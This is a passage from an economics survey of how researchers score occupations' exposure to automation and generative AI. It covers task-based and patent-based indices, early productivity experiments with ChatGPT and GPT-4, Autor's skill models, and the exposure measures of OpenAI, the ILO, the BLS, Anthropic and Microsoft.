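In 2018, Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock assessed individual tasks rather than whole occupations. Online raters used a questionnaire to score about 18,000 O*NET tasks from 1 to 5 for their suitability for machine learning. The questions covered conditions that a learning system needs, such as digital records, quick feedback on whether an answer was right, and tolerance for mistakes. Most occupations had some suitable tasks, but very few consisted entirely of them. The occupations' average scores ranged only from about 2.8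 to 3.9, so small changes in the questions could change their ranking.

Michael Webb's 2020 paper used patents rather than raters to measure how exposed occupations are to AI. He extracted verb-noun pairs from patent titles and from O*NET task descriptions and measured the overlap. If many AI patents mention diagnosing a condition, an occupation whose tasks include diagnosing conditions scores highly. Webb did the same for robots and ordinary software. Robot patents overlapped most with low-paid work, software patents with middle-paid work and AI patents with better-paid work. This was an early sign that AI might not repeat polarization.

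Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans took a more indirect route in 2021. They listed ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and translation, and had raters judge how closely each related to the 52 abilities in O*NET. An occupation's score is the average for its abilities, weighted by how much the job needs each one:

exposure = Σ (weight × ability score) / Σ weight.

If reading comprehension scores 0.9 and stamina 0.2, a job that needs reading four times as much as stamina scores 0.76. A job that needs stamina four times as much as reading scores 0.34. The index does not measure whether AI would replace workers or help them.

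| Score | What receives a score | Some of the highest-ranked jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Whole occupations | Telemarketers, tax preparers, data entry keyers |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | Tasks, then averaged | Concierges, mechanical drafters, funeral directors |
| Webb (AI patents) | Tasks, by overlap with patents | Clinical laboratory technicians, chemical engineers, optometrists |
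| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Abilities, then averaged | Genetic counsellors, financial examiners, actuaries |

These lists have almost nothing in common. Frey and Osborne's resembles a list of routine jobs, although they had dropped the requirement that tasks be routine. The ability index puts highly educated analysts at the top, a group expected to gain under the routine theory. The lists differ partly because a job's chance of disappearing is not the same as its overlap with a technology. But a policymaker deciding whom to retrain in 2021 would have reached very different conclusions depending on which list they used.

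### Jobs that vary too much inside

Giving a whole occupation one score ignores differences between the people in it. Suppose 60 of 100 clerks spend 90% of their time on tasks that a machine could do, and the other 40 spend half their time on them. The average is 74%. If the threshold for being at risk is 70%, scoring the occupation as a whole classifies all 100 jobs as at risk, while scoring each clerk separately classifies 60.

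Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn made this objection in a 2016 OECD paper. Using a survey in which individual workers reported what they did, they estimated that an average of 9% of jobs across 21 countries were at high risk of automation. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) cites this paper and a later OECD one for the general finding that estimates of automation risk shrink substantially once researchers allow for differences within occupations.

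Arntz and her colleagues reached 9% by re-estimating Frey and Osborne's probabilities, the source of the 47% figure, with workers' own tasks. Any mistake in the original judgements about what machines could do therefore went into both figures. The re-estimate corrected how the risk was spread across jobs but added no new evidence on the technology, so the gap between the two figures does not prove that the lower one is right.

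### Scores that stand still while technology moves

A related weakness of the Routine Task Intensity index is that each occupation keeps the same score every year. A clerk's job may be equally routine in 1985 and 1999, but online ordering had arrived only by the later year. Kogan and colleagues point out in slides on their paper that Webb's scores are fixed too. A fixed score cannot explain why an occupation does well in one decade and badly in the next, and it drops out of any statistical comparison of an occupation with its own past.

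Their alternative is to date the technology by its patents. They keep only breakthroughs, meaning patents that differ from earlier ones, resemble later ones and rank in the top tenth on this measure. GPT-4 sorts each occupation's tasks into routine and non-routine, and its sorting agrees well with the older index (a correlation of 0.81). Software then compares the wording of each patent with the wording of the tasks. For routine tasks,

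exposure = (routine share of the occupation's tasks) × ln(1 + S),

where S is the total similarity between those tasks and the breakthrough patents issued in that industry in that year. A second measure does the same for non-routine tasks. If 70% of a clerk's tasks are routine and S is 9, exposure is 1.61. In an industry where S is 1, it is 0.49, and in a year without relevant patents it is zero. The routine tasks closest to Jeff Bezos's patent for one-click buying, for example, belong to order clerks, whose wages later fell.

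Kogan and colleagues linked these measures to US earnings records from the early 1980s onward, which let them follow people who changed jobs. They compared workers at the 90th percentile of exposure with those at the median over the next five years.

| Patents related to | Effect on earnings | Effect on the chance of involuntary job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | −2.5 points | +1.2 points |
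| Non-routine tasks | −1.3 points | +0.5 points |
| Non-routine tasks, for workers in the top 5% of pay among their peers | −4.2 points | +3.8 points |

The records do not show layoffs, so the last column counts people who changed employer and whose earnings change was in the worst fifth. Losses from routine-task technology were about equal for young and old workers, and for graduates and non-graduates.

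The losses from non-routine technology are harder to explain with the 2003 grid, in which such technology makes people more productive. That prediction holds for the occupation as a whole, where employment and wages both rose. But the gains seem to have gone to new entrants, while older and highly paid workers lost because the new tools made their experience with older methods less valuable.

Patents solve the problem of timing, but Kogan and colleagues still assume that a patent resembling a routine task saves labour and that one resembling a non-routine task augments it. When they applied their estimates to AI, they predicted losses mainly for office and administrative workers and possible gains for others, such as personal financial advisers, if the advisers' existing skills kept their value. They called these estimates highly speculative.

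## 2022 to 2024: language models cross the line between routine and non-routine work

### Learning without an answer key

A shortage of labelled examples had kept machine learning out of most office work. Language models removed much of this restriction because they train by predicting the next word of a text, and the text itself contains the right answer. Digitised books and old forum threads can therefore serve as training examples without anyone labelling them.

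Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, give the example of an e-mail refusing an employee a raise. No programmer has written down what makes such a message tactful. A language model can draft a passable one because its training text included many workplace messages, and the tactful ones have patterns in common. Developers then train the model further on smaller sets of examples, some of which include evidence of how well each example worked, such as social media posts with readers' responses. This way, a model can learn what separates good work from poor work, even if the people who do good work cannot explain it.

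Earlier attempts to automate expert judgement relied on what experts could explain. *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) describes the expert systems of the 1980s, which developers built by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into hundreds or thousands of "if…then" rules. These systems helped to diagnose diseases and recommend loans but had little commercial success. One possible reason, suggested by Polanyi's paradox, is that the specialists could state only part of what they knew.

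A language model's ability to do a task depends less on whether anyone can state the rules than on whether people have left enough written records of the task. Drafting a tactful refusal, for example, leaves far more written records than many tasks with simple rules do.

### Mistakes that payroll software does not make

When payroll software is given a case that its rules don't cover, it stops or applies the same wrong rule every month. A language model can always produce a plausible next word, so it may cite a source that doesn't exist or give a figure that isn't in the accounts. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that such errors are hard to detect without expert knowledge and costly to correct. Workers with the least expertise, who need the most help, are therefore the least likely to notice them.

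Language models also do well on some tasks and badly on others that look equally hard to a person. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues called this the "jagged technological frontier". A programmer can usually predict where a conventional program will fail, but users of a language model often learn that it can't do a task only when it fails.

### The first experiments

In January and February 2023, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks each, such as a press release or a delicate e-mail, for *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Between the tasks, they told a random half to sign up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and the other half to sign up for an unrelated text editor. Professionals from the same occupations graded the results from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used the chatbot.

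On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average. The ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, and its grades were 0.45 standard deviations higher. In the control group, people who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second (a correlation of 0.41). With ChatGPT the correlation fell to 0.14, because people with low first grades gained one to two points while people with high first grades kept their grades. The people with high first grades also finished about ten minutes faster.

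The participants seem to have added little to ChatGPT's output. A third of the ChatGPT group submitted the first output unchanged, most of the rest edited it for a few minutes at most, and their grades were no higher than those of raw ChatGPT text. Noy and Zhang also chose tasks that needed neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular company, which suited ChatGPT.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied real work over a longer period. A large seller of business software introduced an assistant built on GPT-3 to 5,172 customer-support workers in stages, so the economists could compare workers who had it with workers still waiting for it. During each chat, the assistant suggested replies that the worker could use, edit or ignore. Those with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. The gain was 30% among less skilled and less experienced workers and close to zero among the best,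 whose conversations became slightly worse. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience without it.

Dell'Acqua's group tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and answer 18 questions about it, from market segments to a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed about 12% more of the questions than those without it, and graders scored their answers about a third higher. Consultants in the bottom half on a preliminary test improved by 43%, and those in the top half by 17%.

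Other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to build up. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 would miss those details without guidance. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants got the answer right, compared with 60% and 71% in the two groups with AI. Both assignments looked like ordinary consulting work, so the consultants had no obvious way to tell that GPT-4 would help with one and mislead them on the other.

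### Why weaker workers gained most

In all three studies the weaker workers gained most, at least on tasks that the model did well. Earlier computers had mostly favored people who were good at non-routine work. A language model does some of the non-routine work itself, such as making a diagnosis or writing a well-judged paragraph, so it helps weaker workers more than those who could already do that work well.

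There is some evidence that weaker workers in the customer-support study were learning from the assistant as well as copying it. Their messages came to resemble those of stronger colleagues, and when a software fault cut off the assistant, workers who had been using it stayed more productive than they had been before they got it. In the writing experiment, the gap between weaker and stronger participants narrowed because many of them were handing in text from the same chatbot. This difference matters for pay, because workers can take what they have learned to another employer, while a worker who only passes on the chatbot's text offers little that the employer could not buy directly.

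Weaker workers also seem to rely on AI more. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that in a trial at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, the weakest fifth of customer-service workers followed the AI's suggestions 39% of the time, compared with 18% for the strongest fifth.

None of the three early studies shows what happens to wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or total labour demand. They note that a firm whose novices become more productive might hire more novices or develop a system that replaces them.

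### Education, experience and the cases where the strong gain

Firms hire people with similar schooling for the same job, so studies inside a firm provide little evidence on whether AI narrows the productivity gap between graduates and everyone else. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tested this outside firms with 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina. Each participant received an e-mail from an imaginary boss, worked through several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group had an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

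Without AI, participants who had completed more than half of a university or other post-school course outscored the rest by 0.55 standard deviations. With AI, the gap was 0.14, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The less educated group improved by 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated group by 0.83. The two groups used the assistant about equally often, but the more educated gave it more specific instructions, and the less educated more often pasted in its whole answer (70% versus 60%).

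Everyone then answered follow-up questions without AI. Less educated participants who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not, a small fraction of their gain while using it. They scored 0.20 standard deviations lower than more educated participants who had used it. AI had closed most of the gap between the two groups while they were using it, but much less of the gap in what they could do alone.

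In some settings, AI mainly benefits stronger workers. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers that found gains mainly among the experienced, and a university debating contest where abler participants gained more. In a field experiment in Kenya, AI business advice did not change entrepreneurs' average profits, but the stronger entrepreneurs gained and the weaker ones lost. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had participants study a technical subject with or without a language model. Skill at prompting the model and at filtering and checking its output predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People without that skill gained little or even lost. According to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), the developers who can evaluate and debug AI output are mostly experienced ones, so access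 to AI widens their lead.

AI narrows the speed gap between two workers if they differ proportionally more in the part of the job it takes over than in the part it leaves to them, and widens the gap if they differ less. Suppose a novice takes 60 minutes to draft a report and 15 to check it, while an experienced colleague takes 20 and 10. If AI does the drafting, the novice's total falls from 75 minutes to 15 and the colleague's from 30 to 10, so the colleague goes from 2.5 times as fast to 1.5 times. If the novice instead needs 60 minutes to draft and 30 to check, and the colleague 30 and 10, the same AI increases the colleague's lead from 2.25 times to 3 times.

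A 2026 model by Benzell and Myers, which Cruces and colleagues describe, formalises a similar idea. In the model, AI's effect on inequality depends on which tasks AI can do and how closely workers' skills in different tasks are correlated, so inequality need not move in one direction as AI improves. The early results may therefore not be permanent. Another reason for caution is that the early studies all tested chatbots or tools that complete a user's text or code, not agents, as *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out.

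### Levelling up among three skill groups

Higher productivity for weaker workers does not guarantee them higher pay, because other workers compete for the same tasks. Autor works through this in his 2026 lecture with the three-skill model, in which tasks run from 0 (the simplest) to 1 (the most complex). Let α_M(i) be a middle-skilled worker's productivity in task i, and α′_M(i) the same worker's productivity with AI. Autor defines levelling up as

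α′_M(i) > α_M(i) for every i below 1, and α′_M(1) = α_M(1).

Middle-skilled workers improve most in simple tasks and not at all in the most complex task. By contrast, an ordinary rise in their productivity would multiply α_M(i) by the same factor for every task i.

The table uses invented numbers and the same starting point as the earlier example, with 30 low-skilled, 50 middle-skilled and 20 high-skilled workers and cut-offs at 0.20 and 0.70. In the ordinary case, middle-skilled workers become 25% more productive in every task. With levelling up, their gain ranges from 50% in the simplest task to zero in the most complex, and averages about 25% over the tasks they originally did. Each step of 0.01 towards more complex tasks adds 4% to the middle group's advantage over the low-skilled and 2% to the high-skilled group's advantage over the middle.

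| | Ordinary rise | Levelling up |
|---|---|---|
| New cut-offs | 0.18 and 0.73 | 0.17 and 0.71 |
| Output | +12% | +12% |
| Low-skilled pay | +4% | −3% |
| Middle-skilled pay | +22% | +21% |
| High-skilled pay | +3% | +9% |

Output and middle-skilled pay rise by about as much in both cases, but levelling up harms low-skilled workers and is much better for high-skilled workers. Middle-skilled workers improve most at the tasks next to those of the low-skilled, so they mainly take over low-skilled tasks. They become hardly better at complex work, so high-skilled workers face little new competition and share in the larger output. Autor thinks the upper cut-off would probably fall, with high-skilled workers taking over some middle-skilled tasks. After an ordinary rise, either low-skilled or high-skilled workers could face more of the competition.

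The low-skilled workers in this model may not resemble the weaker participants in the trials. Noy and Zhang's weakest writers all had college degrees, and even the less educated group in Argentina had finished secondary school. If AI helped the least skilled workers as much as it helped these participants, they could take over tasks from middle-skilled workers.

Autor also considers an assignment model, in which each worker handles one piece of work that can't be divided among several people, such as a client's lawsuit. In this model, the best lawyers earn a premium because the next best are noticeably worse. If AI makes average lawyers nearly as good, the best lawyers face more competition and their premium shrinks. Which model fits depends on whether an employer can divide up the work, and this may well vary by occupation.

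### Many examples and checkable results

If stated rules no longer mark what machines can do, one possible marker is the number of examples a system can learn from. In the customer-support study, the assistant helped most with moderately rare problems. Workers already knew how to solve the common ones, and for some of the rarest the assistant had too little data to suggest anything. This fits the idea that examples matter, but it also shows that their number alone does not predict how much a worker gains.

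Another candidate is whether a computer can check the result. This matters for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method needs a reliable score more than examples of people doing the task well. With a reliable score, a model can also surpass the best people, as Go programs have done. Code suits this method because a computer can run it and check whether it works.

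Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, used this idea to score 17,951 O*NET tasks. They first gave zero to any task that needs a physical body, which removed 44% of them. A language model then rated each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight questions:

- how reliably someone can verify the result;
- whether software can cheaply simulate the setting;
- how much of the relevant information is visible;
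- how much one case differs from the next;
- how many decisions follow from one another;
- how quickly and in how much detail feedback arrives;
- whether software can operate the tools directly;
- whether the task leaves a concrete product to grade.

If S is the average of the eight ratings, the task's score is

(S − 1)/9 × 100,

so an average rating of 8 gives 78. An occupation's score is the average for its tasks, weighted by their importance.

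Data entry keyers (76), proofreaders and payroll clerks score highest on the index, a list that would be familiar to readers of the 2003 paper. The index differs more from scores based on chatbots. Air traffic controllers, nuclear reactor operators and power plant operators rank above the median on it but below the median on the best-known rating of language-model exposure. They produce little text, but instruments quickly show whether an action worked, and software can simulate the plant. The reverse is true of microbiologists, musicians and chief executives, who rank below the median on the index and above it on the language-model rating. The 2003 paper had already listed watching the temperature of a steel line as a routine task, so the older theory would have counted as routine some of the control-room work that a chatbot-based score misses.

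Rankings from two other language models correlate with the original at about 0.97, so the choice of rater makes little difference. The averaging is weaker, because a task whose results nobody can verify could score 1 on that question and 8 on the other seven, and still receive 68, well above the average for computer and mathematical occupations (56). This may explain why marriage and family therapists rank slightly above the median, even though the index's description gives psychotherapy outcomes as an example of results that professionals dispute. If this kind of training requires a checkable result, a low rating on that question should cap the whole score. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not yet tested the index against automation that has already happened.

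### The case for keeping the old line

Some data still support the routine boundary. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, object that most studies count tasks without measuring how much of the job each one takes up. They convert O*NET's survey answers on how often workers do each task into times per year (260 for daily, 2,080 for hourly or more), then divide each figure by the occupation's total. They combine these shares with employment figures, a language model's classification of tasks as routine or non-routine, and an existing rating of whether AI could halve the time a task takes.

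Tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up this much make up 15% of US labour input, and 67% of that is routine cognitive work. On this evidence, a chatbot by itself mostly does work that was already automatable under the old theory. Firms could in principle have programmed these tasks years ago, but many were presumably too small or too untidy to justify the cost of programming, which a chatbot does not need.

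The calculation assumes that every task takes the same amount of time. Suppose a clerk answers the telephone 2,080 times a year, posts entries 260 times and prepares a set of accounts 24 times. Calls make up 88% of the job by frequency, and accounts 1%. If a call lasts five minutes, posting an hour and the accounts a full day, calls take 28% of the clerk's time and accounts 31%. Bouquet and Sheffi tested the assumption by letting non-routine tasks take twice as long as routine ones, and found that the new shares still matched the old ones well. But routine cognitive work's share of chatbot-exposed work would fall from 67% to about half if the non-routine tasks in it took twice as long.

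In the same data, tasks that AI could do in half the time only with software built around the model account for another 42% of labour input. Of that, 70% is non-routine cognitive work, much of it involving other people. Including the tasks that need no such software, about 60% of all the work that AI could speed up this much is non-routine and cognitive. That share would be higher if non-routine tasks took longer.

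So the old line between routine and non-routine work describes what a chatbot could do on its own fairly well, but is a poor guide to what the same model could do with tools. These figures are ratings of what is technically possible, but there is also some evidence from use. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, compared O*NET tasks with about 888,000 sets of instructions for agents that people had published on the code-sharing site GitHub. The occupations with the closest matches differed sharply from those that Frey and Osborne had rated most automatable in 2013. People who publish on GitHub are mostly early adopters with technical skills, so their choices of what to delegate may not be typical.

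## 2023 to 2026: scoring jobs by exposure to AI

### The halving test

Much of the evidence on what a chatbot could do, with or without extra software, is based on one set of ratings, which Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) published in *GPTs are GPTs* less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The ratings estimate how much time a language model could save on a task, regardless of whether the task follows rules.

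Their test is whether a person with access to a language model could finish the task in half the time or less, at equal quality. Quality is equal if whoever receives the work would not notice, or would not care, that a model had helped. Raters put each task into one of four classes:

- E0: a model cannot halve the time without making the result worse.
- E1: a chatbot on its own can halve the time.
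- E2: a chatbot on its own cannot, but software built around it could, such as a program that lets it search a firm's records.
- E3: the software would also have to handle images.

The raters pictured a chatbot that could read about 2,000 words at a time and had no information about recent events. Eloundou and colleagues call their threshold, halving the time a task takes, somewhat arbitrary. They chose a high threshold because it was easy to apply and because they expected real time savings to be smaller than the raters estimated.

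An occupation's exposure is a weighted average over its tasks,

exposure = Σ(v × x) / Σv,

where v is 2 for a task that O*NET lists as core and 1 for a supplemental one. The value x is 1 for E1, 0 for E0, and δ for E2 and E3. The weight δ is the credit a task gets for a speed-up that depends on further software. Eloundou and colleagues calculated their results with δ at 0, ½ and 1, and preferred ½ because such software takes extra investment. Later papers call the version with ½ "β", which has nothing to do with the β in the 2003 model.

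Here is the calculation for a bookkeeping clerk with five tasks, using invented ratings.

| Task | Class | v | Points if δ = 0 | Points if δ = ½ | Points if δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write to customers about overdue bills | E1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Decide which account an untidy invoice belongs to | E2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Match the ledger to the bank statement | E2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Take the cash to the bank | E0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
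| Summarise a new tax rule (supplemental) | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Exposure (points divided by 9)** | | | **0.33** | **0.56** | **0.78** |

If "exposed" means a score above one half, the clerk is exposed in the second and third calculations but not in the first, although her tasks have the same ratings in all three.

The best-known results of 2023 use the middle weight. About 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half. A chatbot alone could halve the time needed for about 15% of all tasks, and a chatbot with extra software could do so for between 47% and 56%. The estimates depend heavily on δ. Based on the human raters' scores, the share of workers with at least half their tasks exposed was 3% when only direct exposure counted and as high as 49% when software-dependent exposure counted in full.

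Computers had mainly displaced people in the middle of the pay scale, but these scores rose with pay. At the middle weight, the share of workers in occupations with a score above one half was 0% at the lowest of O*NET's five levels of job preparation, 35% at the second-highest, and 26% at the highest. Occupations that rely on programming and writing scored high, while those that rely on science and critical thinking scored low. Scores were also lower in occupations with more routine manual work and in those more exposed to robots.

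The ratings of individual tasks are less reliable than these totals. Human raters and GPT-4 each put about 15% of tasks in E1, and they agreed 81% of the time on whether a task belonged there. Two raters who each picked 15% of tasks at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of E1 ratings was only 0.22. It rose to 0.65 when E2 counted in full, and the averages for whole occupations were closer still. The human raters knew language models well but mostly did not do the jobs they were rating. Both they and GPT-4 had trouble rating tasks such as negotiations, where a model could help only if several people changed their habits.

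### How many workers count as exposed

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, redid the 2023 scoring of all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O*NET, using seven openly available language models as raters. They kept the halving test and the four classes but based the ratings on a chatbot that plans, browses the web and works in ordinary office software through the worker's own accounts. As a result, some tasks that needed extra software in 2023 now count as direct exposure.

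They then varied whether the models received evidence and how the seven ratings were combined. With evidence, each model received up to five relevant passages from a collection of about 53,500 news articles and research abstracts, along with six facts about the occupation, such as how often the work involves talking face to face. It also had to split the task into parts and rate it by the part that takes the most time. Without evidence, it received only the occupation, the task and the rating rules. Mouchel and colleagues combined the ratings with either a plain average or a weighted one, with weights chosen to match as closely as possible the record of which tasks people use Anthropic's model Claude for. They call the second method calibration.

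The table shows how many US workers are in occupations that score above one half when δ is ½. The comparable figure from GPT-4's 2023 ratings is 36.2 million.

| | Plain average | Calibrated to use of Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Without evidence | 69.0 million | 49.9 million |
| With evidence | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |

Calibration favors whichever model gives the lowest ratings, because about 92% of tasks have no recorded use of Claude, and a single model gets 51% of the weight. Giving the models evidence also lowers the scores. This doesn't make the models any better at telling which tasks people use AI for, but it does help match the differences in use between whole occupations.

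The weight on software makes at least as much difference.

| Weight on software-dependent exposure (δ) | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | New ratings, plain average | New ratings, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| ¼ | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| ½ | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| ¾ | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
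| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

Both new versions in this table use evidence. GPT-4 had put 41% of tasks in the classes that need software or images, while the new raters put 12% to 24% there. Six of the seven new raters also found more direct exposure than GPT-4 did. Whether the new index finds more or fewer exposed workers than the old one therefore depends on δ. Mouchel and colleagues conclude that no data can determine the right value of δ, because choosing it is a judgment about how much unrealised potential ought to count.

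That is right but incomplete, because part of the disagreement is about dates. Someone who wants to know which jobs AI can speed up this year should set δ near zero, while someone planning a ten-year training programme has good reason to set it near one. Researchers can also use data to tell when a particular piece of software has arrived. The task then moves into E1, and δ no longer affects it. A weight of one half suits neither purpose precisely, and researchers keep using it mainly because it lets them compare their results with those of 2023.

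Some occupations' scores changed a lot in the calibrated version. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Among the lowest-paid fifth of workers, the share in occupations scoring above 0.5 fell from 4.7% to 0.5%, so a retraining programme that used the new scores would reach hardly any of them. The seven models are much smaller than the systems whose abilities they rated, which may have made their ratings too cautious. Nobody has checked those ratings against the ratings of people who do the jobs.

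Exposure scores depend on the rater, even under identical rules. Yin, Vu and Persico found that scores vary substantially with the language model that produces them, according to Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers*. The article calls exposure scores conjecture rather than measurement.

### The ILO index and the US government's categories

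The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, needed scores that would apply outside the United States. In *Generative AI and jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) rated how far generative AI could automate each task in the international classification of occupations. According to Aix-Marseille University's summary, they compared their data with a survey and with several rounds of discussion among international experts, then used the results to build an AI assistant that predicts a score for each task.

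The index sorts exposed occupations into four gradients, based on the average score of an occupation's tasks and how much those scores vary. Occupations in the top gradient have high scores on nearly all their tasks, and those with mixed scores fall lower. The ILO designed the gradients to separate jobs that AI might automate outright from jobs it would more probably change. One worker in four worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure, but only 3.3% of workers are in the top gradient. Gmyrek and colleagues expect most exposed jobs to change and far fewer to disappear.

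Clerical jobs are the most exposed. In high-income countries, 34% of employment has some exposure, and the jobs at the highest risk of automation make up 9.6% of women's employment and 3.5% of men's, according to an ILO announcement republished by the eTrade for all partnership. The ILO's results look more like the old picture of routine work than the American scores do. One reason is that the ILO assesses whether AI could do a task, whereas the halving test measures only whether it could make a person faster.

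In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own ranking, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), which classifies occupations as having low, moderate, high or very high exposure relative to other occupations. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that the Bureau combined five existing sources. Three compare the abilities of AI with occupations' tasks or skills, and the other two record what people ask Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. The very high group contains 206 occupations, including web developers and customer service representatives.

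The Bureau warns that its ranking does not show whether AI would replace the people in an occupation or help them, and that it does not predict what will happen to their jobs, pay or productivity. Combining five sources reduces the effect of quirks in any one source on the ranking, but not the effect of errors they share. Because the categories are relative, they would not change if better AI raised every occupation's exposure by the same amount.

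### What people use Claude for

Another way to score jobs is to record which tasks people already give to AI. Claude's maker, Anthropic, publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches a sample of conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks without identifying the users. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, used its data from August and November 2025 to calculate what they call observed exposure. For a single task, as Mouchel and colleagues write out the formula,

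coverage = U × F × a.

U is 1 if the task appears at least 100 times in work-related use, and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if the 2023 ratings put the task in E1, E2 or E3, and 0 otherwise. The factor a is 1 if all of the use is automation and ½ if all of it is augmentation, and mixed use falls in between. An occupation's observed exposure is the average coverage of its tasks, weighted by the share of working time that Claude estimates each one takes.

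Suppose the clerk spends 30% of her time assigning invoices, 30% matching the ledger to the bank statement, 15% on letters, 15% on tax rules and 10% on trips to the bank. People often hand invoices over to Claude entirely, work with it on letters and tax summaries, and seldom use it to match bank statements. Her observed exposure is then

0.30 × 1 + (0.15 + 0.15) × ½ = 0.45.

Assigning invoices is an E2 task, but it counts in full because the formula depends only on whether people use Claude for it. This avoids the argument over δ, at least for tasks people already use Claude for.

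The measure shows a wide gap between possible and actual use. On the 2023 ratings, AI could speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered 33% of it. The 2023 raters judged that a chatbot alone could speed up authorising drug refills, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no sign of anyone using Claude for that. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Customer service representatives came next, and data entry keyers were at 67%. Programmers and keyers are at opposite ends of the routine scale, since programmers solve new problems while keyers copy figures. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, had no observed exposure.

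F is the weak point in the formula. Tasks in E0 made up only 3% of Claude use, so leaving them out makes little difference at present. But the measure is meant to follow AI into new work, and a task that the raters judged impossible for AI in early 2023 will still score zero even if a new model can do it and many people use Claude for it.

### Automation and augmentation

In the Economic Index, a conversation counts as automation when a person delegates work to Claude and as augmentation when the person collaborates with it. A language model reads each conversation and assigns it to a type. The index's first report, which Kunal Handa and colleagues published in early 2025, used five types. In the two that count as automation, the person either hands over a whole task with little discussion or mainly passes back results, such as error messages, until the work succeeds. In the three that count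 as augmentation, the person improves a piece of work together with Claude, asks for an explanation, or asks Claude to check work the person has done.

By this count, 57% of conversations in the first report were augmentation and 43% were automation. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that automation made up 77% of use through businesses' own software, where there is often no person for Claude to collaborate with.

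These categories describe who carries out the steps, not what happens to jobs. When a junior clerk asks Claude to explain a reconciliation, the exchange counts as augmentation, yet the firm may no longer need the senior clerk who used to explain it. A newsletter that Claude writes for a shopkeeper counts as automation, but it replaces nobody if she would never have written it herself. The half weight for augmentation is therefore a guess. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that their measure involves many such judgements, and report that the ranking of occupations hardly changes when they make different ones.

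### Microsoft's applicability score

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, built a similar measure at Microsoft from 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, between January and September 2024. They matched conversations to 332 broad work activities that many occupations share, whereas Anthropic matches them to the tasks of particular occupations. They also classified the user's goal and the AI's action separately. Someone who asks why a printer has jammed wants to repair equipment, while the AI gives technical advice. In 40% of conversations, the user's goal and the AI's action had no work activities in common.

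For each occupation,

applicability = Σ (C × completion × scope × w).

C is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of use, and 0 otherwise. Completion is the share of conversations in which the AI finished what the user asked for, scope is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and w is the activity's importance in the occupation. Suppose a job consists of writing reports (w = 0.5), answering enquiries (0.3) and lifting boxes (0.2). If completion and scope are 0.8 and 0.5 for reports and 0.9 and 0.6 for enquiries, and nobody asks Copilot about lifting boxes, the score is 0.20 + 0.16 + 0 = 0.36. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate one score for users' goals and one for the AI's actions, then average them. The size of the scores depends heavily on the 0.05% threshold, so they are better for ranking occupations than for estimating how much of a job AI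 can do.

The scores correlate at 0.73 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, which is reassuring given how differently the two teams worked. But they have almost no relation to pay (a correlation of 0.13), which casts doubt on the 2023 finding that exposure rises with wages. The scores come from consumers' conversations, so a student who asks for an explanation of photosynthesis could raise the score for teaching. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a later study of Copilot in workplaces, avoids much of that problem. It gives computer and mathematical jobs a score of 0.64 and breaks each score down by activity, such as analysing data.

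### Whose conversations?

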